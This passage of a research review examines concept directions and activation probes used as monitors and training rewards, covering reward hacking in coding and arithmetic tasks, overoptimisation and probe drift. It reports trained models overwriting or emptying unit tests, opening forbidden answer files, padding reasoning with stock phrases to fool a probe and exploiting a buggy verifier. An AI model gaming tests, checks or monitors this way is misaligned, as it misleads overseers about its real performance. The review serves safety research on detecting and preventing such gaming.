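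Wu and Tang used nearly the same LeetCode task with two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. Their reward-hacking direction, computed from 60 sentence pairs, separated hacks from other programs with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached 0.51 to 0.57. The direction transferred surprisingly well from so few pairs, though the pairs did describe reward hacking in other settings.

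For each rollout they computed the score s along the direction and standardised it within the group:

zᵢ = (sᵢ − mean of s)/(standard deviation of s)

They then tried two penalties before computing the advantages. The additive one subtracts a multiple of z,

r′ = r − α · max(z, 0)

and the multiplicative one scales the reward of any rollout with a positive z,

r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

Here σ(z) is the sigmoid function used in a logistic probe, not a standard deviation. Both used α = 2. The table shows how often the model hacked on test problems when it could overwrite the tests, and the share of problems it solved when it could not.

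| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed as the policy wrote its rollouts | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
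| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

In the second row, Wu and Tang removed any positive component along the direction while the policy generated its training rollouts. This method also uses the direction during training, so its weak result does not measure how well steering a finished model would work. They attribute the result to the fact that training could still change the weights in ways that bypassed the blocked direction.

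The same direction did worse than the judge with one penalty formula and better with the other, so the formula matters at least as much as the source of the score. Wu and Tang did not test the judge's verdicts with both formulas. They also chose α based on its results on Phi-4-mini, which favours their method on that model. But the same α worked on Llama, and the multiplicative penalty cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

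The score presumably came from the activation at a token in the response, although the paper describes taking it from the prompt's last token. A model reads from left to right, so the activation at the prompt's last token is the same for every rollout of a prompt. If the score came from there, every z would be zero and neither penalty would have any effect. Yet the penalties clearly worked, and the scores separated hacks from other programs. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method needs to know which token was used.

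The second problem is that the multiplicative formula, which Wu and Tang describe as a discount, can turn a positive reward negative. When z is positive, σ(z) is above 0.5, so at α = 2 the factor 1 − 2σ(z) is negative for every rollout with an above-average score. If half the programs in a group are hacks with the same score, each hack has z = 1, and its reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6.

This may be why the penalty works. At α = 1 the formula only discounts the reward, and the same hack still earns 0.9, more than the 0.5 given to a program that compiles but fails. The hacking rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, and larger values brought little further improvement.

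The formula also penalizes honest programs that happen to score above average, and every group has some unless all its scores are equal. Yet when no loophole was available, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it. The penalty could have so little effect if the scores of honest programs are unrelated to whether they are correct. Correct programs that score below average keep their full reward, so training still favors correctness on balance. It would do so less strongly if correct programs tended to score high along the direction.

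Here too, the policies seem to hack because honest attempts earn few rewards. At first they often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new checks. They then switched to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded, and after about 25 steps returned to hacking with tests that only print a message. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, although Llama did.

### A random direction for comparison

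Wu and Tang did not train with a random direction, so their results do not show whether any penalty of this form would disrupt hacking. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did train with one in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from Goodfire. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into a target number. The prompt gives a range that contains the target and forbids the model from opening a file that contains the answer.

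The penalty was based on the projection of the layer-19 activations onto a direction for cheating. The highest value in each rollout was standardised within the group of rollouts, and a multiple of the result was subtracted from the reward. One version of the direction was the difference between the mean activations on synthetic examples of honest and dishonest software work. Another was a probe trained on the model's own permitted and forbidden actions.

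With no penalty, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from 15% to 100% within ten updates, and a penalty along a random direction made no difference. A penalty along either cheating direction stopped the policy from opening the file, and it solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. Discarding the rollouts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs, which is consistent with Wong and colleagues' experience.

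The effect carried over to chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened that file in 30% of episodes. Training on the number task raised this rate to 99% without the penalty and lowered it to 0.4% or less with the penalty.

However, the policy had an unusually easy alternative to cheating. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the policy could earn the full reward by learning that pattern. By Nanda's rule, the penalty only had to make opening the file less attractive than doing so. On LeetCode, the alternative is improving at programming, which is harder.

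Fel and colleagues also shrink the penalty in groups whose task rewards are nearly equal. This prevents the problem described earlier, in which every rollout in a group fails and only the monitor's score distinguishes them. But the penalty also disappears if every rollout in a group cheats and earns the same reward, so the method can stop cheating while it is still uncommon but could not correct a policy that already cheats every time.

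### Comparing probes with simple text checks

Reward hacks such as opening a forbidden file or redefining run_tests() leave an obvious trace in the text, so a trainer should check whether a probe detects anything that a few lines of code would miss.

Jiang and colleagues compared a text check with monitors that use the model's activations. The text check is a logistic regression on 22 features of the finished files, which describe how the code and tests are built and whether the program contains inputs or outputs copied from the tests. It had an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.987 for the best monitor that used activations alone. The text check did slightly better when the model could edit the tests (0.991 against 0.981), but the activation monitor did better when it could not (0.997 against 0.973). Combining the two kinds of evidence gave an AUC of 0.997.

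The text check also worked as a training penalty. Only 1.2% of passing programs contained cheats, about the same as with the activation-based penalty. The comparison may slightly favour the text check, because the judge that labelled the data had access to some of the same features. Activations have the advantage that a monitor can read them before the program is finished.

A less sturdy text check scored programs by the words they contained. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 after 240 steps of training against it, by which point 46% of passing programs cheated. The cheating programs had mostly lost their comments, which the check had relied on. An activation monitor that was not used in this training still caught 96% of the cheating programs. Cheating without using particular words is easier than disabling a test without changing the structure of the code.

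A 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, is the clearest case of a probe adding almost nothing. The model had to work out sums such as 25 − 12 − 18, and a deliberate bug made the grader also accept the result of treating every minus as a plus. The model began to exploit the bug only when the prompt contained the wrong answer as a hint, an example of copying the hint, and longer sums that were harder to do honestly. Within about five training steps, it was copying the hint every time.

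A linear probe detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the policy had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was 0.565, barely better than guessing.

The experimenter then changed the grader to require at least four lines of working, to try to produce a hack that was harder to see. The policy could still have earned the reward by writing plausible steps and ending with the hinted number, but it almost never did, so training had almost no examples of this to reinforce. In this single run, the policy learned to do the sums properly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

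## When the score improves and the behaviour does not

A separate check can detect when a model hacks a maths or coding task. When a concept score is all or a large part of the training target, training may raise the score while the behaviour stays the same or gets worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Two of the clearest examples of this failure with concept directions are student projects from a Stanford reinforcement learning course. Both used small models and mostly one training run per condition, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

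### A correctness probe as the only reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) worked with Qwen2.5-0.5B on a number game. The model has to reach a target by combining three or four given numbers, using each exactly once. Given 97, 11 and 46, for example, it can reach 62 with 97 − 46 + 11. It writes out its reasoning and then one or more answers. A checking program gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else.

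They first trained the model with the checker as the reward. Then they fitted a logistic-regression probe to the activation at the token that ends the reasoning, just before the answer. On new problems, the probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.98.

The probe was useful for choosing among finished answers. A single answer was correct 54.9% of the time. When the model wrote 16 answers and the probe picked one, accuracy was 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. A version with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8.6 points the same way.

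Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the entire reward and kept the checker only to monitor the result. Run A started from the model already trained with the checker, and run B started from an earlier version that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

| Training step | Run A: probe | Run A: checker | Run B: probe | Run B: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
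| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

For 20 steps, run A looked harmless. By the end, both policies had almost perfect probe scores and were much worse at the game.

The project reports a fall in accuracy from 0.57 to 0.32, but the figures fit better as the checker's average score, which includes 0.1 for each readable wrong answer. If every wrong answer was readable, the share of correct answers fell from about 0.52 to 0.25. In a separate test after training, the share of rollouts whose first answer was correct fell from 0.55 to 0.24 in run A and from 0.29 to 0.07 in run B.

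### What the policy exploited

To find out what the probe was rewarding, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock reasoning phrase, such as "let me", "step by step" and "therefore". In the model trained with the checker, 15% of rollouts contained at least three kinds, and the number of kinds correlated with correctness at 0.32. After run B, every rollout contained at least three kinds, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the policy wrote that it would give a step-by-step analysis, then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

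The explanation is plausible because the probe was trained on rollouts in which orderly reasoning and correct answers tended to occur together, and the phrases were easier to produce than correct arithmetic. In the earlier example of deception and formality, style likewise accounted for most of the change because it was easier to change.

But the phrases can't be the whole explanation. Before training on the probe, 12.5% of wrong rollouts already contained at least three kinds of phrase. If the probe had scored all of those like correct ones, its AUC could hardly have exceeded 0.94. Run A also reached the same probe score by writing many answers one after another instead. Some of the fall in the correlation was unavoidable, because once every rollout is full of such phrases and few are correct, little variation is left to correlate.

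The policy's internal representation may also have changed. The probe read activations from a copy of the model that Yeung and Ramaswamy call frozen, but they reloaded the copy from the latest policy in every round. The same text could therefore get a higher score later in training, which could not happen if the copy had stayed fixed.

They attribute the collapse to the policy's "gradient access" to the probe. The phrase is misleading, because in all their experiments the probe only supplies a reward and no gradient passes through it.

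### Steering before and after training

Yeung and Ramaswamy also steered the model along the probe direction at the end of its reasoning, before and after run A, and compared the effect with that of random vectors. The table shows the accuracy of the answers that followed.

| Steering strength | Before: probe direction | Before: random | After: probe direction | After: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
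| 0 | 57.7% | – | 23.7% | – |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before training, the probe direction had no clear advantage over a random one. Afterwards, it did 8.3 points better than random at strength 1. Another direction that predicted correctness, but that training had not targeted, did no better than random. The researchers conclude that training on the score gave the probe direction some causal influence over the answers.

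The evidence for this is weak. After training, steering along the probe direction gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than steering along a random vector, but each setting used roughly 100 partly written solutions, so the gap is about eight answers. Before training, the random vector had done better by 7.2 points. Steering along the probe direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over no steering, so most of the 8.3-point gap comes from the random vector lowering accuracy.

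### Variants that kept the checker

Two other ways of using the probe during training avoided the collapse. One multiplies the two scores:

r = checker × probe

A correct answer's reward is now its probe score, while a wrong answer's reward is at most 0.1, however high its probe score. A convincing wrong answer can still get a higher reward than a correct one, but only if the correct one's probe score is below 0.1.

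The other variant uses the probe as a filter. The policy generates eight rollouts per problem, the trainer keeps the four with the highest probe scores, and their rewards come only from the checker. Both variants started from the same model as run B and trained for 100 steps. The accuracies below come from a separate evaluation, so they can be compared with each other but not with the earlier figures.

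| Training reward | First answer correct | Answers per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Checker × probe | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Checker, after filtering with the probe | 59.8% | 0.91 |

Neither accuracy gain is statistically significant when the analysis uses one rollout per problem, so the probe did no harm here but may not have helped either. The filter clearly changed the policy's style, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as committing early and getting the answer right. However, an average of 0.91 answers per rollout means that at least 9% of rollouts contained no answer.

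They also propose using the probe only as a baseline, in place of the average reward that trainers usually subtract. For rollout i in a group of G, the advantage would be

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σ vⱼ, summed over the other rollouts j

where r is the checker's reward and v is the probe's score. Since the subtracted term doesn't depend on rollout i, it leaves the average update unchanged, and the policy has nothing to gain from a higher probe score. They wrote the code for this version but did not compare it with ordinary training.

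Yeung and Ramaswamy rank these designs by how much gradient access the policy has to the probe. The maximum reward for a wrong answer explains the results better. It is nearly 1 when the probe is the only reward, and at most 0.1 in the variants that avoided collapse. But all of those variants need a checker, and trainers are most tempted to use a concept direction when they don't have one.

### A sycophancy vector that steers well

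The arithmetic direction classified well but barely steered the model. The other Stanford project began with a direction that steered very well, a persona vector for sycophancy that the student computed at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding this vector with a coefficient of 2 raised the sycophancy score that a judge model gave to answers to open-ended questions from 4 to 90 out of 100, and the text stayed coherent.

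The student then trained the model with GRPO on 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. In each prompt, the user says they are fairly sure of an answer, which is always wrong. The full reward was

r = correct − judge/100 − (p + 15.96)/2.22

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and the judge's score, from 0 to 100, measures how far the model's reasoning defers to the user's belief. The projection p is the score along the persona vector when the original model reads the response. In the original model's own responses, p had a mean of −15.96 and a standard deviation of 2.22. For comparison, the student also trained models without the last term, and without the last two. The table shows how the trained models differed from the original on 200 new questions.

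| Reward | Correct answers | Judge's score | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +3.5 points | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correctness and judge (two runs) | +5.0 and +8.0 points | −4.43 and −7.48 | +0.29 and +0.22 |
| Correctness, judge and projection | +0.5 points | −1.69 | −2.76 |

When the reward included the projection, the projection fell by more than one standard deviation, but the change in judged sycophancy was not statistically significant and was smaller than the change from rewarding correctness alone. This result comes from one run, so adding the projection may not have made the outcome worse, but it clearly did not bring the improvement that such a large fall would suggest.

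The reader here was truly frozen, so the policy could earn a higher reward only by changing its text. To measure how much of the fall in the projection came from the text, the student had both the original model and the trained policy read the trained policy's responses. Compared with the original model reading its own responses, the projection was 2.01 lower with the original model as reader and 2.76 lower with the trained policy as reader. The change in text therefore accounts for 2.01 of the 2.76 fall, or 73%.

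The remaining 0.75 comes from the trained policy representing the same text differently. The reward was computed from the original model's activations, so a change in the policy's own processing could not have raised it. The change must be a side effect of the weight changes that altered the text, rather than a way to help lower the score, as the student suggests. The student made the same comparison for one run with only the correctness and judge terms, and the two readings were almost identical, at +0.32 and +0.29.

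The weighting was part of the problem. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation counted as much as turning a wrong answer into a right one, or lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0. The projection term therefore dominated training, which may be why correctness hardly improved. A smaller weight might have worked better, but the student tried only one weight.

The weighting does not explain why judged sycophancy barely changed when the projection fell so much. The persona vector came from open-ended conversations in which the model flattered users and adopted their opinions. The multiple-choice task called for short factual explanations, and a general sycophancy judge that checked for flattery scored these explanations near zero. The student therefore wrote a new judging prompt about deference to the user's stated belief. If the vector mostly tracks flattery, the original responses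 contained little flattery to remove, and training could lower the projection only by changing something else.

The steering test could not have revealed this, because it showed only that adding the vector produces sycophancy on open-ended questions, starting from a score of 4. Training lowered the projection on a different task, where the relevant behaviour was a subtler kind of agreement.

### Rewards for robots

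*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study of robot control, reports a similar gap outside language models. The study used sparse autoencoder features from Octo-Base, a general robot policy, in a simulator. The features followed the phases of a task, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers used them as a reward to choose among candidate action sequences, without training the policy.

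The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes. It did equally badly when sequences were chosen at random or using random features. The unmodified policy had succeeded in all four episodes, so the reward could not have improved on it. The study used four episodes and no training, so it shows little more than that the score can rise without better results.

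*CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies using learned rewards that score a robot's behaviour from images. The task was to open a drawer without opening a distractor. With three learned rewards, successes and wrong-object failures both became more common. With the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures did not rise. A learned reward can make both the intended behaviour and a related failure more common, and a trainer who looked only at the success rate would miss the increase in failures.

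### Overoptimisation of reward models

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in ordinary reward models, where they call it overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses that the large model had labelled. They then optimised a policy against a small model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

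The true reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the curves were close to

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy, so it acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

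*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an example with three responses to show why true quality can start to fall as the reward rises. The reward in this example is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant property.

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Irrelevant property | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
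| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Among the responses the policy writes at first, the reward is an excellent guide, with a correlation of 0.88 with true quality. Now suppose training multiplies each probability by e^(η × reward), as in the idealised update described earlier, where a larger η means more optimisation:

| η | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
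| 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 160 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

At first, training mainly replaces fair responses with good ones, so quality rises. Once the fair responses are nearly gone, training can increase the reward only by replacing good responses with hacks. This adds the last 0.02 of reward and cuts quality in half.

Random error in a reward would not produce this decline. Suppose the score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response with score s is then

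s × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, quality rises half as fast as the score, but it always rises, so a fall in quality must have another cause. The score may stop tracking quality on text unlike the examples used to derive it, or it may depend on a property that usually accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Both probably happened with the arithmetic probe. The policies trained on its score wrote far more stock phrases, or far more answers, than the model did in the probe's training data.

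More labels help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove under a simplified model that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality across responses, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K of about log(pM), moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises the limit by only 40% to 50%, unless p is very small. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed this pattern closely, although Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled responses instead of training policies.

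The bound does not apply directly to concept directions, because it assumes that the labels are the only information about quality. A direction also draws on what the model learned from its original training text, which may be why Wu and Tang needed only 60 sentence pairs to recognise reward hacking in code. But that knowledge doesn't stop optimisation from eventually reaching text where the direction means something else.

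The same problem occurs with scores that are not learned. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training against an imperfect verifier raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. More than half of the answers already exploited the verifier before this training began, so GRPO had many such answers to reinforce.

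### Which checks would have predicted failure

A probe's accuracy on fixed data did not predict these results. The arithmetic probe had an AUC of 0.98, but using it as the only reward ruined the policy. Wong and colleagues' medical probe helped despite an AUC of 0.65, because they used it only to discard answers while a grader supplied the reward.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain part of this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the damage from a mistake depends on how likely the policy is to write the misjudged response. In a simplified setting, they prove that wrong rewards for very unlikely responses have little effect over a limited amount of training. An undeserved low reward for a common, mediocre response can even help, by stopping the policy from settling on it. They designed accuracy measures that account for these differences.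 These measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still poorly.

A reward can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that this happens when the policy's typical responses get nearly equal rewards, because the policy gradient is then very small. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect this problem.

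Steering was no better at predicting whether a direction would work as a training target. Steering with the arithmetic probe had no clear effect and steering with the sycophancy vector had a very strong one, but neither score worked as a target. When a frozen reader computes the reward, it only has to rank texts, so how strongly a direction steers is weak evidence of whether it will work.

In the sycophancy experiment, freezing the reader did not stop the policy from finding text that the original model represents as less sycophantic. Prasad and colleagues' work on hallucinations succeeded with a frozen reader, so freezing the reader seems compatible with either success or failure.

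Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers is the test most like training, because it optimises the same score. But the arithmetic probe passed that test too, and choosing among 16 answers optimises the score much less strongly than training does. A larger n makes the test stricter. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, though even that many samples may not include the text that a policy will learn to write.

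A reward model can also pass a test showing that it ignores style and still be exploited in training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. When they reworded solutions without changing the mathematics, the scores from two 7-billion-parameter reward models usually changed by less than 0.1. But when they used one of the two to train a small Qwen model on difficult competition problems, the Qwen model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned a perfect reward without solving any problems. They also trained a policy with a smaller version of the other reward model, though they had not run the rewording test on that version. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

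The policy in these experiments was probably too weak for the problems, so training could hardly have improved its reasoning. For a trainer, the more useful result is that 43% of the reward gain came from style when Tiwari and colleagues trained the policy on the smaller reward model. On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 for the original policy's solutions to 0.641 for the trained policy's. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered it to 0.472. In the earlier test, rewording had barely changed the larger reward model's scores. The difference may be due to that model's size, or to the earlier test's use of existing solutions, whereas training pushes the policy towards wording that the reward model scores highly.

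## Whether the direction keeps its meaning during training

A score can also become misleading because researchers compute a concept direction from one set of weights, which training then changes. After that, the same vector may track something else, even on the same text. This direction drift takes several forms.

### Four kinds of drift

Let d₀ be the direction computed from the original model, and d₁ the direction that the same method and examples give after training.

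| Kind of drift | What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The direction that the examples give | Cosine between d₀ and d₁ |
| Misreading | How well d₀ separates those examples | AUC of scores along d₀ in the trained model |
| Altered steering | What adding d₀ does to behaviour | Steering before and after training, with a random vector for comparison |
| Reclassification | Which concept the model represents a behaviour as | Scores of new examples of the behaviour, labelled without the probe |

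One kind of change can occur without the others. Two refusal directions at right angles can both work, so the direction can rotate without causing misreading. *RefusalGuard* (2026) separates two ways in which fine-tuning might weaken refusal: the activations of harmful prompts may move away from the region associated with refusal, or the region itself may change. The cosine can miss the first. If the activations of harmful prompts merely move closer to those of harmless ones along d₀, the mean difference gets shorter without changing direction, and the cosine stays at 1.

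Reclassification is the hardest to notice. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the first for "shortcut" and the second for "routine repair". A trainer computes the shortcut direction from ordinary sentences and uses it to penalise programs that overwrite their tests.

| Text | Activation before | Activation after | Shortcut score before | Shortcut score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in favour of a shortcut | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
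| Sentence in favour of honest work | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | −3 | −3 |
| Program that overwrites the tests | (4, 1) | (−1, 5) | 4 | −1 |
| Honest program | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The sentences give the direction (1, 0) both times, so the cosine between the two directions is exactly 1. The AUC on sentences is also 1.0 both times. But the model now represents overwriting the tests as a repair, and the penalty falls on honest programs instead. Only scoring actual programs would reveal the problem.

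### Stability in short reinforcement-learning runs

Wu and Tang recomputed three directions (shortcut, deception and awareness of being evaluated) after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, in models trained with and without the chance to overwrite the tests. Each recomputed direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original.

They measured those cosines on general sentence pairs, so the figures rule out rotation but not reclassification. They also found that in the runs where the model learned to hack, the average shortcut score of its programs rose along with the hacking rate, so the model still represented hacks as shortcuts. However, neither of these trained models had faced a penalty on the direction, and without one, training puts little pressure on a model to reclassify its hacks.

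To test for misreading, Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted one correctness probe before reinforcement learning with the checking program and another afterwards, then used both to read the later model. The old probe had an AUC of 0.953 and the new one 0.982. Using the old probe to choose among 16 answers reduced the accuracy gain by 1.8 points. Surprisingly, the old probe's AUC on the later model was higher than the 0.912 that a probe reached on the earlier model. Correctness had become easier to read, which more than made up for the change in the best direction.

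Unlike in these two cases, training in the hallucination experiment optimised the score under test. Prasad and colleagues thought their reward probes might work less well on the trained policy than on the original model. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 interventions, once from the original model's activations and once from the policy's. The shares of errors corrected and retracted were essentially the same.

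This comes from one run, and the probes use attention, so it isn't direct evidence about a single vector. Training also gave the policy no reward for representing its text differently, because the reward always came from the original model. Scoring with a frozen model doesn't guarantee stability, though. The student project on sycophancy also did this, and the trained policy's text scored lower on its own activations than on the original model's.

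### Movement under fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning seems to move directions much more. Du and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models for ten epochs on reasoning problems and general dialogue, without penalising or rewarding the refusal direction, and recomputed that direction during training. It turned steadily away from its starting position in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The rotation was larger in deeper layers of the two Llama models and largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

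The step from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to a chat model is larger still. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found very low cosine similarity between the two models' refusal directions. Steering the chat model with the base model's direction had limited success.

After smaller changes, an old direction can still be useful for altering behaviour. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) computed a safety direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model and used it to edit the weights of eight related models, most of them fine-tuned by other developers. On average, these models scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model. The edit raised their scores by about 8.5 points, with little change in general ability or in how often they refused harmless requests. In a family of Qwen models, the edited versions also ended up safer on average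 than the original chat model, but they lost more general ability and refused harmless requests more often.

For a trainer who wants to keep using an old probe, whether it still reads the model accurately matters more than whether the direction has rotated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two chat models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the probes' AUC had fallen by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Quantisation, which only stores the weights less precisely, caused such a fall in 2%.

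How often the probes degraded also varied widely by concept. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmfulness and 8% for refusal. The refusal probe rarely degraded this much even though one of the updates trained refusal directly. This fits with Du and colleagues' results if the refusal direction can rotate while the old one still works well enough for detecting the concept. The comparison is loose because Duan's refusal probe is used to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe, not to detect whether the model refuses.

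The information itself mostly survives. When Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

A probe's error rate at a fixed threshold can change seriously even when its AUC is stable, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of harmfulness probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a publicly released update. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

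How much this matters depends on how training uses the score. An equal rise in all scores doesn't affect GRPO if it only compares scores within a group. But a trainer who discards every rollout above a fixed threshold could start losing 15% of the good ones.

Shire and Kim's AUCs were far more stable than Duan's. One likely reason is that Shire and Kim's main results use each probe's selected layer, while Duan's cover six layers, including poor ones. The training updates also differed. Shire and Kim mention a concurrent study that followed frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two models. Most of the gap between old and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage, which matches the contrast between Duan's results and Shire and Kim's. They also cite Tsatsos, who found that the rotation of a safety direction does not reliably predict whether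 an old probe will keep working.

### Change within a conversation

A direction can change its meaning without any change in the weights. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction to Gemma 3 27B from yes-or-no questions, using the activation at the answer. They then asked questions after various conversations and summed a margin over them:

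margin = Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)]

A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative one that the direction has reversed.

The factuality direction reversed easily. When the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of opposite answers, false answers to basic science questions scored as more factual than true ones. An ethics direction also reversed. These directions may have tracked which answer fit the situation, like the lie detectors that tracked obedience.

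Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new factuality direction on training data that included opposite-day examples. They tested it after two role-played conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model praises the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Answers to general science questions kept roughly the same scores, but the margin became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation.

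In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, which suggests that the role the model plays matters more than the content it reads. The effect was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version. In separate tests, steering could also have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation.

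There were only a few conversations. Whether a model has conscious experience is open to dispute, but the chakra conversation has a clear correct answer.

These results matter for training because a frozen reader still responds to context. Freezing its weights guarantees the same score for the same text, but a false claim may score differently after different conversations. A policy rewarded for factuality could in principle learn to set up a role in which its false claims score well, though nobody seems to have tested this. Trainers can at least include long conversations and role-play among the examples they use to check the direction.

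### Freezing, anchoring or retraining

One of the three main ways to deal with drift is to use a frozen reader, a second model that reads the policy's text and whose weights stay fixed. This avoids the drift that comes from changing weights, but it requires running the extra model and can't detect changes in the policy that don't show up in the text.

Anchoring keeps the policy's own scores close to their original values, as in Du and colleagues' constraint on the refusal direction. It suits a model that already behaves well. But it protects only the scores it covers, and only on text like the training data. In the example above, the model would have satisfied a constraint on the ordinary sentences throughout training, even as it reclassified its hacks.

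The probe can be updated as the model changes, and the update can be quite small. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, which brought the share flagged back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled text, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed repair in a test of 216. However, Shire and Kim found that such maps preserve the AUC but often leave the false-alarm rate well off target.

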